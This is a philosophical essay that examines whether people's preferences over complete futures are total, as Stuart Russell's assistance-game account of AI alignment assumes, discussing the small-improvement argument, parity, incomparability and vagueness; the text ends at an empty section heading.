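# Incomplete preferences and the claim that people can rank all possible futures

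## What a total ranking of futures assumes

A person's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor ranks them equally. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that preferences are complete. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) recounts that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked their readers to accept "for the moment" a person whose preferences are "all-embracing and complete", and that the statistician Leonard Savage made the comparability of any two acts his first axiom. Economists and philosophers have argued about the assumption for decades. It now matters in AI research too because, on some accounts of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want), a machine should serve a person's ranking of possible futures. A future here is a complete way a life or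 the world could go from now on, and a total ranking places one of any two futures above the other or ranks them equally.

### The claim

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) states the claim as a thought experiment. He asks the reader to imagine two films, each showing a life the reader might lead, so detailed that watching one is a virtual experience of living it. After watching both, he writes, "you could say which you prefer, or express indifference". The films show the viewer's own life, but Russell means preferences to cover everything a person might care about, however far off, including other people's lives. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) states the claim more briefly, describing human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each.

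Three principles for building machines rest on this notion of preference. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can, it starts out not knowing what they are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from what people do. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* turns these principles into a mathematical model called the assistance game. In the simplest version, one human and one robot act in the same world, and a payoff function scores the results for the human. Only the human knows the function, but the robot's job is to maximise it. The robot therefore starts with a probability for each function the human might have and revises those probabilities as the two interact.

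The robot does not know which payoff function is the human's, but every candidate it considers ranks all the futures it covers. The robot therefore never considers that she might have no ranking of some pair of those futures. More elaborate versions allow for humans who do not know their own preferences, but that is different from having no payoff function.

Russell calls preference an idealisation that fails to match reality in several ways; for example, people's preferences change as they grow up. He compares assuming a rational human to an engineer's assuming a rigid beam, which is useful as long as the real beam bends only a little. He also concedes that the two-film claim may be stronger than he needs. To keep machines from catastrophe, it is enough that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it to them in detail. This weaker claim requires much less than a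 total ranking, since a person could rank every tolerable life above every catastrophe and still leave thousands of pairs of tolerable lives unranked.

So a single unranked pair would refute the claim as stated, but it would not show that the idealisation is bad. The idealisation would be bad only if such pairs were common or arose in the decisions that matter most. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think the problem is serious enough to count against what they call the preferentist approach, which they say dominates the field. They point out that reward and utility functions assume complete preferences, and that methods for inferring a person's goals from her behaviour and for training AI systems on human comparisons both rely on such functions.

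### Preference, indifference and the two axioms

We can define all the terms using one relation, "at least as good as", as the person judges it. For two options A and B, we can ask whether A is at least as good as B and whether B is at least as good as A.

- If only the first answer is yes, she prefers A. If only the second is yes, she prefers B.
- If both are yes, she is indifferent.
- If both are no, she has a preferential gap.

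*Completeness* is the axiom that the last case never occurs. *Transitivity* is the axiom that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Together, they imply that if she is indifferent between A and B, and someone then improves A even slightly, she must prefer the improved A to B. Philosophers use this consequence to test for indifference in the small-improvement argument.

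People can violate either completeness or transitivity without violating the other. Russell's example of inconsistency is a customer who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Her preferences are complete because she can compare every pair, but they form a cycle, so whatever pizza a robot serves her, she would prefer another. Russell concludes that a machine can satisfy only the consistent part of her preferences, such as her preference for any pizza over none. If a customer instead has a gap between plain and sausage, the robot can serve her either one and she will not prefer anything else on the menu. We can therefore learn little about gaps from Russell's remedy for cycles, and gaps may not need a remedy.

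Representing preferences with a single utility function requires both axioms, completeness and transitivity. The function *u* assigns each option a number so that *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B. For any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the preferences must be complete. "At least as large as" is also transitive among numbers, so the preferences must be transitive too. With finitely many options, the two axioms are also sufficient, because scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as puts them in the right order. (Infinite sets of options need a further condition, and so do lotteries if a lottery's utility is to be the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.) If a person leaves some pair of options unranked, it is still possible to assign numbers that match every preference she does have, but those numbers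 will also rank the unranked pair in a way her preferences don't determine.

How strong an assumption completeness is depends on what "prefer" means. If preferring is just choosing, completeness is almost trivially true, since a person who must take one of two options will take one. Cailloux and Destercke define preference more strictly, as an attraction to one option, or an equal attraction to both, that stays stable over a reasonable stretch of time and under irrelevant changes in how someone presents the options. On that definition completeness could easily be false, and experiments can test it. Russell also distinguishes choices from preferences. He treats simple choices between sketchily described options as indirect evidence of what a person prefers, which is why he uses the films.

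### Four reasons for having no answer

A person faces two possible futures. In future A she stays near her ageing parents, and in future B she takes up research abroad. Futures A+ and B+ are the same as A and B, except that she has 500 euros more a year. She prefers A+ to A and B+ to B because she can use the money. When someone asks her to choose between A and B, she cannot say which.

She may be indifferent. Unlike the other possibilities, indifference is a way of ranking the two futures. She considers them equally good, would accept a coin toss between them, and would prefer either one if 500 euros were added to it.

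Or she may lack facts, such as how her father's health will hold up or whether the post abroad will last beyond its first contract. Some of the missing facts may be about herself, such as how lonely she would be in a foreign city. Russell has deliberately never eaten durian, a fruit that some people rank above all others and some liken to sewage. He says that no amount of thinking will tell him which group he belongs to, but he could find out by tasting it.

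A third possibility is that she has the facts but has not finished thinking. Russell compares this to judging two positions in the board game Go, where the player can see everything relevant but still cannot work out where each position leads. She may also be undecided about what matters. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Bryce Goodman (2021) describes a donor who hesitates between Save the Children and Greenpeace because she is unsure whether a child's life or the protection of the oceans should matter more to her.

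The remaining possibility is a lasting gap, in which she knows what there is to know and has thought it through, but still neither prefers one future nor finds them equally good. Goodman, whose examples of hard choices include living close to one's parents or setting off on one's own, suggests identifying such cases by asking whether the choice would still be hard if she had perfect knowledge of all the relevant facts and of everything that bears on their importance. If it would, neither ignorance nor unfinished thinking can explain the difficulty. Nobody has ever had such knowledge, so the question is more useful for defining a lasting gap than for detecting one, and to the person choosing, a gap may feel much the same as a very long deliberation.

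Russell's films in effect remove lack of knowledge and difficulty of calculation as reasons why a person might be unable to rank futures. They present each future in full detail, let the person experience it virtually, and show how each life turns out, so the person does not have to work it out. Russell's view is that the question already has an answer, "based on who you are now", in the same way that your liking or disliking durian is settled before you taste it, even if you cannot yet tell. Goodman objects that some options are neither better nor worse than each other nor equal, even for a fully informed chooser, and that no reward function a machine might learn can represent this. He relies on the philosopher Ruth Chang's proposal that such options stand in a fourth relation, parity, and anyone who rejects parity will want a different explanation of the same cases.

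Russell's durian analogy seems to me to be the weak point in his case, or at least to support only half of what he uses it to show. Trying durian produces one reaction to one thing, but someone who watches two films has two reactions and must then weigh them against each other. There may well be a fact about how each film would strike her, but it does not follow that there is a fact about which reaction outweighs the other. Russell is more careful a sentence or two earlier, where he expects a clear preference to emerge "in many cases". That would be enough for a useful idealisation, but completeness has to hold in every case.

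The economist Amartya Sen calls incompleteness *tentative* when a person has not yet ranked a pair but might do so with more information or thought, and *assertive* when the claim is that the pair cannot be ranked even with more of either. Indifference is neither, since a person who is indifferent has ranked the pair as equal.

Cailloux and Destercke describe two families of decision-aid methods that illustrate the same contrast with numbers. In one, a rule compares options by their scores on three criteria. An option counts as at least as good as another if it scores at least as well on two of the three, unless it falls short by two points or more on any one (a veto). Suppose the options are (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). The first scores higher on only one criterion, so it doesn't count as at least as good as the second. The second scores higher on two, but it is vetoed because it falls two points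 short on the third. Neither option is therefore at least as good as the other, and further information wouldn't change that, because the scores and the rule are already complete.

In the other family, the gap is in what the adviser knows. Suppose he knows only that a client prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), and assumes that a criterion on which two options tie makes no difference to her choice between them. He can infer that she prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but nothing about how she compares (1, 1, 1) with (0, 2, 2), although she may have a firm view of that pair. A machine in an assistance game is in the adviser's position. Its uncertainty is tentative, and it would be a mistake to confuse the machine's not knowing a person's ranking with the person's not having one, or the reverse.

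A gap in a person's preferences can close even if it was not tentative. Russell separates preference update, in which a person learns more about what she already prefers, from preference change, in which her preferences become different. If the woman in the example goes abroad and after five years ranks B firmly above A, we cannot tell from her certainty alone whether she discovered an old preference or acquired a new one.

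### Several values, one ranking

Someone can value two different kinds of good and still rank every combination of them, so the difference between family and research doesn't by itself explain her difficulty. A shopper who will always swap two apples for three oranges, or the reverse, can score each apple 3 and each orange 2 and rank every basket by its total. Four apples and an orange (14) beat one apple and five oranges (13). Her ranking has gaps only if she has no settled rate of exchange. Suppose she is sure only that an apple is worth at least one orange and at most two. The choice between the same two baskets then comes down to three apples against four oranges. The oranges are worth more at the low rate and the apples at the high rate, and she has no basis for picking a rate in between.

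Chang makes the general case in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection. She distinguishes two terms that other writers often conflate. Items are *incommensurable* if no common scale of units measures them both precisely, and *incomparable* if no positive relation of value, such as "better than" or "as good as", holds between them. Items can be compared without such a scale, since one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. She also insists that every comparison is made in some respect. Philosophy may be better than pushpin for gaining understanding and worse for hand-eye coordination, but it can't be better in no particular respect. For the choice between A and B, the respect is something like "how good a life this would be for her, all told", and a claim that the two are incomparable has to mean incomparable in that respect.

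She argues against inferring incomparability from diversity by inventing a very bad painter, Talentlessi. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo cannot be compared in creativity because musical and pictorial creativity consist of different things. Then Mozart could not be compared with Talentlessi either, since Talentlessi has the same kinds of creativity as Michelangelo, in a feeble form. But Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi. So even if Mozart and Michelangelo cannot be compared, the difference between musical and pictorial creativity is not the reason.

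Chang then imagines a line of painters from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the one before. She argues that such a small difference cannot turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who is not, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. This second argument is less secure. It has the same form as the puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, and people who think comparability can fade gradually will resist it. The first argument does not depend on the second.

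Having only one value does not guarantee a ranking either. Pleasure may be a single value, but the slow pleasure of lying in the sun differs in quality from the sharp pleasure of long-awaited good news, and Chang sees no reason in principle why such differences could not leave two pleasures unranked. More of a value is also not always better, since a person can be too friendly. The number of things the woman in the example cares about therefore does not settle whether she can rank A against B. That depends on whether she has some way to weigh years near her parents against years of the work she wants to do.

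## Hard cases and the small-improvement argument

The woman who must choose between staying near her parents (A) and taking up research abroad (B) cannot say which future she prefers. She may have a gap in her preferences, or she may be indifferent. In the small-improvement argument, we tell the two apart by making one option slightly better and checking whether she then prefers it.

### The argument

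In her case it runs as follows:

1. She does not prefer A to B, and she does not prefer B to A.
2. She prefers A+, which is A with an extra 500 euros a year, to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. So she is not indifferent between A and B.

Since she neither prefers one future nor is indifferent, she has a preferential gap.

Suppose, for contradiction, that she were indifferent between A and B. Then she holds A to be at least as good as B. She also holds A+ to be at least as good as A, so by transitivity she holds A+ to be at least as good as B. Since she does not prefer A+ to B, she must also hold B to be at least as good as A+. Transitivity then makes A at least as good as A+, which contradicts her preference for A+ over A. The premises also imply a second gap in her ranking, between A+ and B. If she ranked B above A+ or level with it, she would have to prefer B to A, which the premises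 rule out.

In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa. In 1974 he described someone who, judging by utility, prefers neither of two options, and who may still prefer neither after one of them gains some other value, such as justice. Savage had already used related premises to distinguish preference from indifference in behaviour. In the mid-1980s the legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied the argument to value. Chang adapted one of Raz's examples, which compares a career as a clarinettist with a career as a lawyer. If neither career is better, and ten dollars more in salary would not make the clarinettist's career better, then the two careers were not equally good to begin with.

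Jean-Paul Sartre describes a more serious choice in his lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). During the German occupation of France, a student asked him whether to leave for England and join the Free French forces or stay with his mother, who had lost her elder son in the fighting of 1940 and now lived only for him. Sartre told the story to argue that no moral doctrine could settle the student's choice, but it also illustrates the small-improvement argument. Suppose a friend offers the student a slightly more comfortable route to England. He would prefer it to the original route, but it would be odd if the extra comfort decided whether he left his mother. If he had valued leaving and staying exactly equally, the extra comfort would have to decide it.

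In Sartre's version, the student also doesn't know what would happen if he left. He might get stuck in Spain on the way, or reach England and end up filling in forms in an office. But even if he knew he would arrive and fight usefully, it would seem no easier to weigh his mother's claim on him against the war.

Chang adds that all the premises must compare the options in the same respect, or the argument equivocates. If the student is asking what he morally ought to do, the comfort of the journey is irrelevant. A better test would offer him something that bears on his duty, such as a neighbour who will look in on his mother now and then. The woman's 500 euros are already relevant, because she is asking how good her own life would be.

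### From choices to whole futures

Russell's claim is about complete futures, whereas careers and journeys to England are only parts of a future. But if someone cannot rank A against B, they also cannot rank two futures that are alike except that one contains A and the other contains B. Chang uses a similar device to compare values in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. She imagines God picking a possible world in which a woman called Mary lives and asking which would add more to Mary's well-being there, a good romantic relationship or her favourite dessert. Because the rest of the world stays fixed, the comparison isolates what each one adds.

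Real futures do not differ so neatly, because moving abroad changes whom the woman meets, how her father spends his Sundays and much else. The argument still works if the two films differ only in what follows from staying or leaving. A more serious difficulty is that the details may settle which future she prefers. If the film in which she leaves shows her father dying in the first spring, she may know at once that she would rather have stayed. So her hesitation over two one-line summaries does not show that she would hesitate over the films.

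The premises therefore have to hold for finished films. In one film she stays, in another she leaves, and in a third she stays and has an extra 500 euros a year, which she spends on slightly better holidays. A critic of total rankings may choose the details, since Russell's claim covers every pair of futures. The critic can give her father twenty more years in fair health and let the post abroad last, so that both lives go well and she still has strong reasons on each side. If the premises hold for one such set of films, she has no total ranking of futures.

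That would leave open how common gaps are and how much they matter. One could extend the argument to roughly measure a gap's width by raising the 500 euros until she prefers to stay. If 600 is enough, a machine that treated the two futures as equal would make only trivial mistakes, but if even 50,000 is not, the gap covers differences she cares about a great deal. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou has examined a "huge-improvement" version of the argument, which she finds more promising than the original, though she thinks it can also be answered. She suggests that if options are ever incomparable, the source is within at least one of them, which cannot be neatly classified as positive, negative or fairly neutral.

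### Doubts about the premises

The size of the improvement matters, even though the premise that she prefers A+ to A looks the safest. Suppose that A, B and A+ are worth 0, 6 and 12 points to her, and that she notices only differences of 10 points or more. She will notice no difference in value between A and B, or between B and A+, but she will still prefer A+ to A. All the premises will seem true to her even though she has a complete ranking. Chang proposes making improvements bigger when they fall within the margin of error. In this example, any two futures that she cannot tell apart from B are less than 20 points apart, so an improvement of 20 points or more would rule out unnoticed differences as the explanation.

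The woman could certainly notice a difference of much less than 500 euros a year between two otherwise identical futures. But a defender of total rankings can say that she needs a larger difference when the futures are unlike each other, so no particular sum is certain to be large enough. The objection then becomes the claim that she prefers one future without knowing it.

Transitivity is open to a different challenge. The philosopher Thomas Raleigh points out that someone who is sure that preferences are complete can accept the same judgments and conclude that transitivity fails. She would be indifferent between A and B, and between B and A+, yet prefer A+ to A. Because the judgments alone do not determine which axiom to give up, Raleigh calls the standard form of the argument a "red herring". He is right if the question is only whether preferences are complete. But a total ranking needs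 both axioms, so she does not have one whichever axiom fails. Raleigh's point affects how we should describe her preferences, but it does not restore the single utility function that she is assumed to have in Russell's assistance game.

In 2010 the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza argued against accepting the premises together, because the reasons we may have for believing each one conflict. For example, we might think that she prefers neither A nor B because the two strike her as about equally good, but then we should expect 500 euros to give her a preference. Or we might think that 500 euros would not do so because she is very unsure which future is better, but then, for all we know, she already prefers one of them. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that modifying one of the premises avoids the conflict.

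The objection was also directed specifically at using the argument to show that *rational* preferences can be incomplete, which requires that a rational person could have all the attitudes in the premises at once. Russell's claim is about the preferences people have, so it is refuted if even one actual person has those attitudes, even for bad reasons.

### Preferring one without knowing it

Perhaps there is an answer and she has not found it. People often call this reply epistemicism, after the view that a vague word such as "bald" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Donald Regan, a philosopher of law who answered Raz at length in 1989, defended it for value. He held that either one of two things is better or they are equal, whether or not anyone can tell. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl note in *The case for comparability* (2023) that Regan's later argument appeals to the requirements of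 practical reason and covers only goodness in the philosopher G. E. Moore's special sense.

Chang answers by looking at questions on which a person is her own authority. Suppose you must choose between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You taste both, and neither tastes better. To test whether they are equally good, you add whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it, and taste again. The improved pie still tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet, so the original pie and the sorbet were not equally good. An expert couldn't correct you, and learning more about the desserts wouldn't help you rank them.

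More serious choices can have the same form. A patient choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year may judge that neither would hurt more, but that they would not hurt equally. When a person is not the authority, Chang argues that choosing does not require knowledge. Someone walking to work can be certain enough that the kitchen light is off to keep going, though they would need to be more certain if a child's safety were at stake. Chang thinks a person can sometimes be certain enough, in the same way, that neither option is better and that they are not equal.

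This deals well with ignorance about the options but less well with ignorance about oneself, which Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) rely on in *Consequences of comparability*. They hold that everyone's preferences are complete, and that the small-improvement argument is persuasive only because people assume they can always tell what they prefer. Someone choosing between two cuisines for dinner may detect neither a preference nor indifference, but common sense allows that it can be hard to know which she would rather have. The verdict on the sorbet and the pie may likewise be wrong if taken at face value, because a person may have a preference or be indifferent without being able to tell.

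If the woman has a hidden preference, something about her must make it true, even though the facts about which career is better might not depend on her. Dorr and colleagues suggest that readers who want to define preference by behaviour count a person as preferring the option that she is *more* disposed to choose. On that definition, the woman might prefer A because she would pick it 51 times out of 100. Her preferences would then be complete, but that slight lean towards A might depend on her mood or on which future someone described first. Cailloux and Destercke require a stable attraction, so they would not count it as a preference. A better case for hidden preferences would include a reason to think that one always exists, and Dorr and colleagues look for that reason in the logic of ordinary language.

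### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue that every comparative expression in natural language obeys a principle they call Comparability. If two things can each have some degree of a quality, then one of them must have at least as much of it as the other. The condition excludes cases such as comparing the square root of two with the Eiffel Tower in height, since a number has no height. They start from inferences that speakers treat as valid. For example, people who learn that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's infer that Kyle's is better. That inference would be a mistake if the papers could be unranked, because Taylor's could then fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. People don't make the same mistake with relations that plainly have gaps. Nobody infers that your computer is part of my carburettor from the fact that my carburettor is not part of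 your computer.

Believers in gaps might say that speakers who compare two papers assume the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with the conditional "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−". The sentence sounds fine even if one paper is better written and the other more accurate, and a listener who objected that the papers might not be comparable would seem to have missed the point.

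Their other main argument needs only the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't, which they call Strong Monotonicity. Suppose a clarinettist's career is not good, but would become good if its salary were raised enough, ten dollars at a time. At some step, a career that is not good, C, becomes one that is, C+. If a law career can be unranked against the clarinettist's career both before and after a ten-dollar raise at other salaries, the same should be possible here, so some law career L should be unranked against both C and C+. But L is better than C if L is good, and worse than C+ if it is not, so it cannot be unranked against both.

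Someone who keeps Strong Monotonicity can say that there happen to be no gaps at exactly this step, but that seems arbitrary. She would also have to say the same about the steps at which a career becomes very good, extremely good, or one of the best, which would leave hardly any room for gaps anywhere. Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) replies directly to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable values.

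A small example shows that giving up the principle is at least coherent. Score careers out of ten for satisfaction and for security. Let one career be better than another if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one, and let a career be good if it scores at least 5 on both. Then (5, 5) is good and (4, 9) is not, but neither is better than the other. Anything at least as good as a good career is also good, as it should be. Dorr and colleagues accept that theorists may define relations with such gaps and may find them useful, but they think that the English word "better" does not work this way. They find it obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good.

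The argument about salaries also implies that if one pair of careers is unranked because satisfaction and security are hard to trade off, we should expect many similar gaps, at every level of salary and quality. We cannot infer from this how often people meet such gaps in the choices they face.

Dorr and colleagues also explain why the small-improvement argument can seem convincing. One explanation is that "better" is vague, and people say "not better" when they are entitled to say only "not definitely better". Another is that people shift to a finer standard of comparison partway through the argument. A hiring committee can truthfully call two CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that one extra class of teaching experience would have made one of them better. On this account, the first premise uses a coarse standard, the improvement draws attention to a fine one, and no single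 standard makes all the premises true. This second explanation fits the CVs well but Sartre's student less well, because comparing his options more finely does not make him any readier to say which he prefers.

The argument so far is about comparatives, and "prefer" is not one. Dorr and colleagues extend it to preferences by claiming that a person prefers *x* to *y* exactly when she likes *x* more than *y*. It does sound incoherent to say that she likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it, and in Irish and Finnish the natural way to express a preference is with a comparative. If the claim is true and liking obeys Comparability, then everyone's preferences are complete.

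By the same reasoning, everyone's preferences are transitive, even those of irrational people, because "more than" is transitive. Russell's pizza customer, whose preferences are cyclical, could not exist. Dorr and colleagues accept this and count it in their favour. They suggest that people who find complete preferences incredible should reject the link between preference and liking, and keep Comparability. That is good advice, and most decision theorists would probably take it, since they think people really do make the mistake of having cyclical preferences. But without the link, the completeness of a person's preferences no longer follows from the logic of "better" and "more".

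### Gaps in preference and gaps in value

Someone can accept the version of the small-improvement argument about what a person prefers and reject the version about what is good. According to Dorr and colleagues, the philosopher John Broome accepts that the ranking of goodness is complete but seems willing to allow that a rational person's preferences may be incomplete. One way to combine these views is to say that preferring *x* to *y* means judging *x* to be better. The woman's preferences could then be incomplete because she may be sure that one of A and B is better, or that they are equal, without having judged which of these is true.

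A person may prefer one of two options even if neither is better and they are not equally good, at least if preferring an option is more than judging it better. Someone can prefer vanilla to another flavour while thinking that neither is better. Similarly, a lawyer may be quite clear that she prefers the law even if the two careers are unranked as careers.

Even if the argument about value succeeds, it shows only that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Chang concluded that no two bearers of value are incomparable, and she now explains hard choices by parity. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza objects that the argument cannot show whether the options are incomparable or whether vague comparatives make their ranking indeterminate. These disputes are about why the ranking of value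 is missing, and none of the explanations would by itself give the woman a preference.

Russell wants machines to satisfy preferences. Even if there is a complete ranking of what is good for a person, it would not fill the gaps in her preferences. A machine that used this ranking to choose between A and B would be promoting what is good for her, which is a different aim from satisfying her preferences.

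## Four accounts of options that are not ranked

Suppose that the small-improvement judgments about the woman's two futures are right. Neither staying near her parents (A) nor research abroad (B) is better, and staying with an extra 500 euros a year (A+) is better than A but not better than B. Philosophers who agree about this still disagree about how A and B are related. Some think that no relation of value holds between them. Others think that one does, but that it is not "better", "worse" or "equal". A third view is that it is vague which of those three holds, and a fourth is that a reasonable person may rank the pair either way. Most of these philosophers are writing about goodness, which here means how good a life each future would be for her. Their accounts apply to her preferences only so far as she is trying to prefer the better life.

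### Incomparability

Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the modern debate to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In a 1958 lecture, Berlin suggested that different kinds of liberty may conflict because they are absolute values with no common measure. Bernard Williams later pointed out that such a claim can mean several things. The weakest is that no single unit measures all values, and the strongest is that no conflict between values has a rational solution. The weakest claim does not rule out a total ranking, because comparing two lives does not require a common unit.

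Joseph Raz applies the term "incommensurable" to options rather than values, and uses it to mean "incomparable". Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal in value. He uses the small-improvement test to identify such pairs. On his view, someone who knows that neither life A nor life B is better, and that they are not equally good, knows all there is to know about how they compare.

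Raz also gives a reason to expect gaps in people's rankings. He argues that some relationships consist partly in refusing to exchange them for other goods. A man who would consider giving up time with his wife for money does not have that kind of marriage. If the woman thinks of her parents in this way, no salary abroad could compensate her for leaving them. But refusing to trade may still involve a comparison. Someone who would not give up time with his wife for any sum seems to rank that time above the money.

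The main objection to incomparability starts from a view that Chang attributes to many philosophers, that a person is justified in choosing an option only if it is at least as good as the alternative. On this view, if A and B are incomparable, the woman cannot justify choosing either, and if such pairs are common, people cannot justify much of what they do. Defenders of incomparability can reply with Amartya Sen's weaker standard, that a choice is rational if no available alternative is better. Choosing either A or B meets this standard, and choosing A fails it only when A+ is also available. Chang doubts that the standard is always enough. John Broome rejects incomparability on other grounds, but he does not think a rational person must believe one option is better before she can choose. In his view, Buridan's ass, which starved between two equal piles of hay, died because it was irrational.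 He seems right, and this greatly weakens the objection.

If Raz is right, there is no fact about which of A and B ranks higher. The true ranking of futures therefore leaves A and B unranked, and any total ranking is wrong about that pair.

### Parity

Raz concludes that two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equal. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, rejects this inference. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would overlook equality and wrongly conclude that two equally good things cannot be compared. Chang thinks that people who recognise only "better", "worse" and "equal" make the same mistake by overlooking a fourth relation, parity. She describes the difference between two things on a par as having a size but no direction.

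Her chaining argument for parity uses a line of sculptors from the hopeless Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. If a slight change in one respect can never make two very different things incomparable, Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. But neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and by the small-improvement test they are not equally creative. So a fourth relation, parity, must hold between them.

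Chang herself limits the principle about slight changes to cases where people can balance the relevant considerations against each other. Suppose that we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's, and that one state of affairs is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then a state that gives two people well-being levels of 10 and 9 is incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. If the first person's level in the second state rises from 9 to 10, that state becomes better than the first, so a slight change has made the two states comparable.

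A series of small changes can also introduce something new. If we gradually raise a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point she joins the rich, which may matter apart from the money. Chang replies that she needs only one series that introduces nothing new, and the sculptor example seems to be one. The limit on balancing matters more for the woman's two futures. A and B may be on a par if she can weigh some time with her parents against some research, but if she can say only that a life with more of both is better, they are incomparable even on Chang's view.

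The argument also has the same form as the sorites, or puzzle of the heap. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that "comparable" is vague, as "heap" is, and that the chaining argument gets its appeal from this vagueness. Mozart may stop being comparable with the sculptors somewhere on the way up to Michelangelo, even though we cannot point to the step where it happens. Chang had already replied that comparability, unlike baldness, does not seem to come in degrees, though she was not sure that this settled the matter. Even if "comparable" were precise, a believer in incomparability could say that one sculptor is the last who is comparable with Mozart, and Chang's principle would merely contradict this. The chaining argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already find that principle obvious.

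Derek Parfit had a similar idea, which he called imprecise equality. He thought that some comparisons would remain imprecise even if we knew all the facts and our concepts were not vague. Chang argues in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that the relation Parfit described is not a kind of equality and that he should have accepted parity instead.

If parity exists, every pair of futures may be comparable and people may still lack a total ranking, because in some pairs neither future is better and the two are not equally good. A single utility function cannot represent such pairs. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each future a range of values instead of one number cannot represent parity either.

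### Vagueness

Broome thinks that A and B seem unranked only because "better" is vague, as "bald" and "red" are. He explains vagueness using sharpenings, the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. A sharpening of "a better life for her" might fix how much a year of research counts against a year near her parents. A is better than B on some sharpenings and worse on others, while A+ is better than A on every sharpening. The small-improvement judgments are therefore right if "not better" means "not definitely better", but they do not show that any pair is unranked.

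In 1997 Broome argued that vagueness rules out real gaps. He compared a fixed option A with a long row of versions of B, from a miserable post abroad to a splendid one. A is definitely better at the miserable end, and B is definitely better at the splendid end. He then supposed that there is a real gap somewhere in the middle, where the versions of B are definitely neither better nor worse than A, nor equal to it.

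1. Because "better" is vague, there is no sharp line between the versions in the gap and the versions that are definitely better than A. There must be borderline versions in between. Call one of them B*.
2. B* is a better post than any in the gap. A is definitely not better than those, so it is definitely not better than B*.
3. It is not definite that B* fails to be better than A, since B* is a borderline case.
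4. The *collapsing principle* covers this situation. If X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.
5. So B* is definitely better than A, and it was not a borderline case after all.

Similar reasoning rules out borderline cases at the lower edge. A real gap would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe for a word like "better". Broome concluded that the row contains no real gaps, only a stretch where it is indeterminate both whether the post abroad is better than A and whether it is worse.

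Elson found a counterexample to the collapsing principle in step 4, which is attractive because B* seems to have the upper hand over A. He prefers to take his holidays in large countries but does not otherwise care about their size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is a borderline case. It is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination for him than France, but it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. By the same reasoning, China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

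In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome accepts that Elson's example refutes the principle as a general truth. He still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases, since the example is contrived. The example does not refute a weaker principle, which concludes only that Y is definitely either better than X or equal to it. This weaker principle would also rule out real gaps, but Broome finds nothing to recommend it except that it avoids the counterexample.

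He now relies more on the fact that gaps seem to be graded. As we move up the row of posts abroad, the case for ranking each post above A should get stronger. Vagueness explains this, because a better post ranks above A on more of the sharpenings. In a real gap, a poor post and a good one would stand in the same relation to A. Broome admits that this is not conclusive, since a believer in gaps might explain the gradation another way.

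Chang objects that people settle vague cases and hard cases differently. Suppose Jack is sorting people into "bald" and "not bald", and nothing depends on the result. Herbert is a borderline case, so Jack may as well toss a coin. If Jill tosses a coin and puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack have no real disagreement. But if they sort Mozart and Michelangelo differently for creativity, they have a disagreement that a coin toss would not settle. Some defenders of vagueness reply that the question only seems to stay open because so much is at stake in choices such as careers. Chang answers with the example of a teacher deciding which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. Very little is at stake, but the teacher would not answer the question by declaring one of them the winner.

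This is a good objection to the idea that hard cases are just questions about how to use a word. It is weaker as evidence for parity, because the question would also seem to stay open if one painting were more beautiful but nobody could tell which.

On Broome's account, each sharpening of "better than" gives a total ranking of futures. Many of these rankings are admissible, and none is the correct one. But on every sharpening, A is better than B, worse than B or equally good, so it is definitely true that one of the three holds. Someone could therefore agree with Russell that any two futures are ranked but deny that there is a particular ranking for a machine to discover.

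### Several permissible orderings

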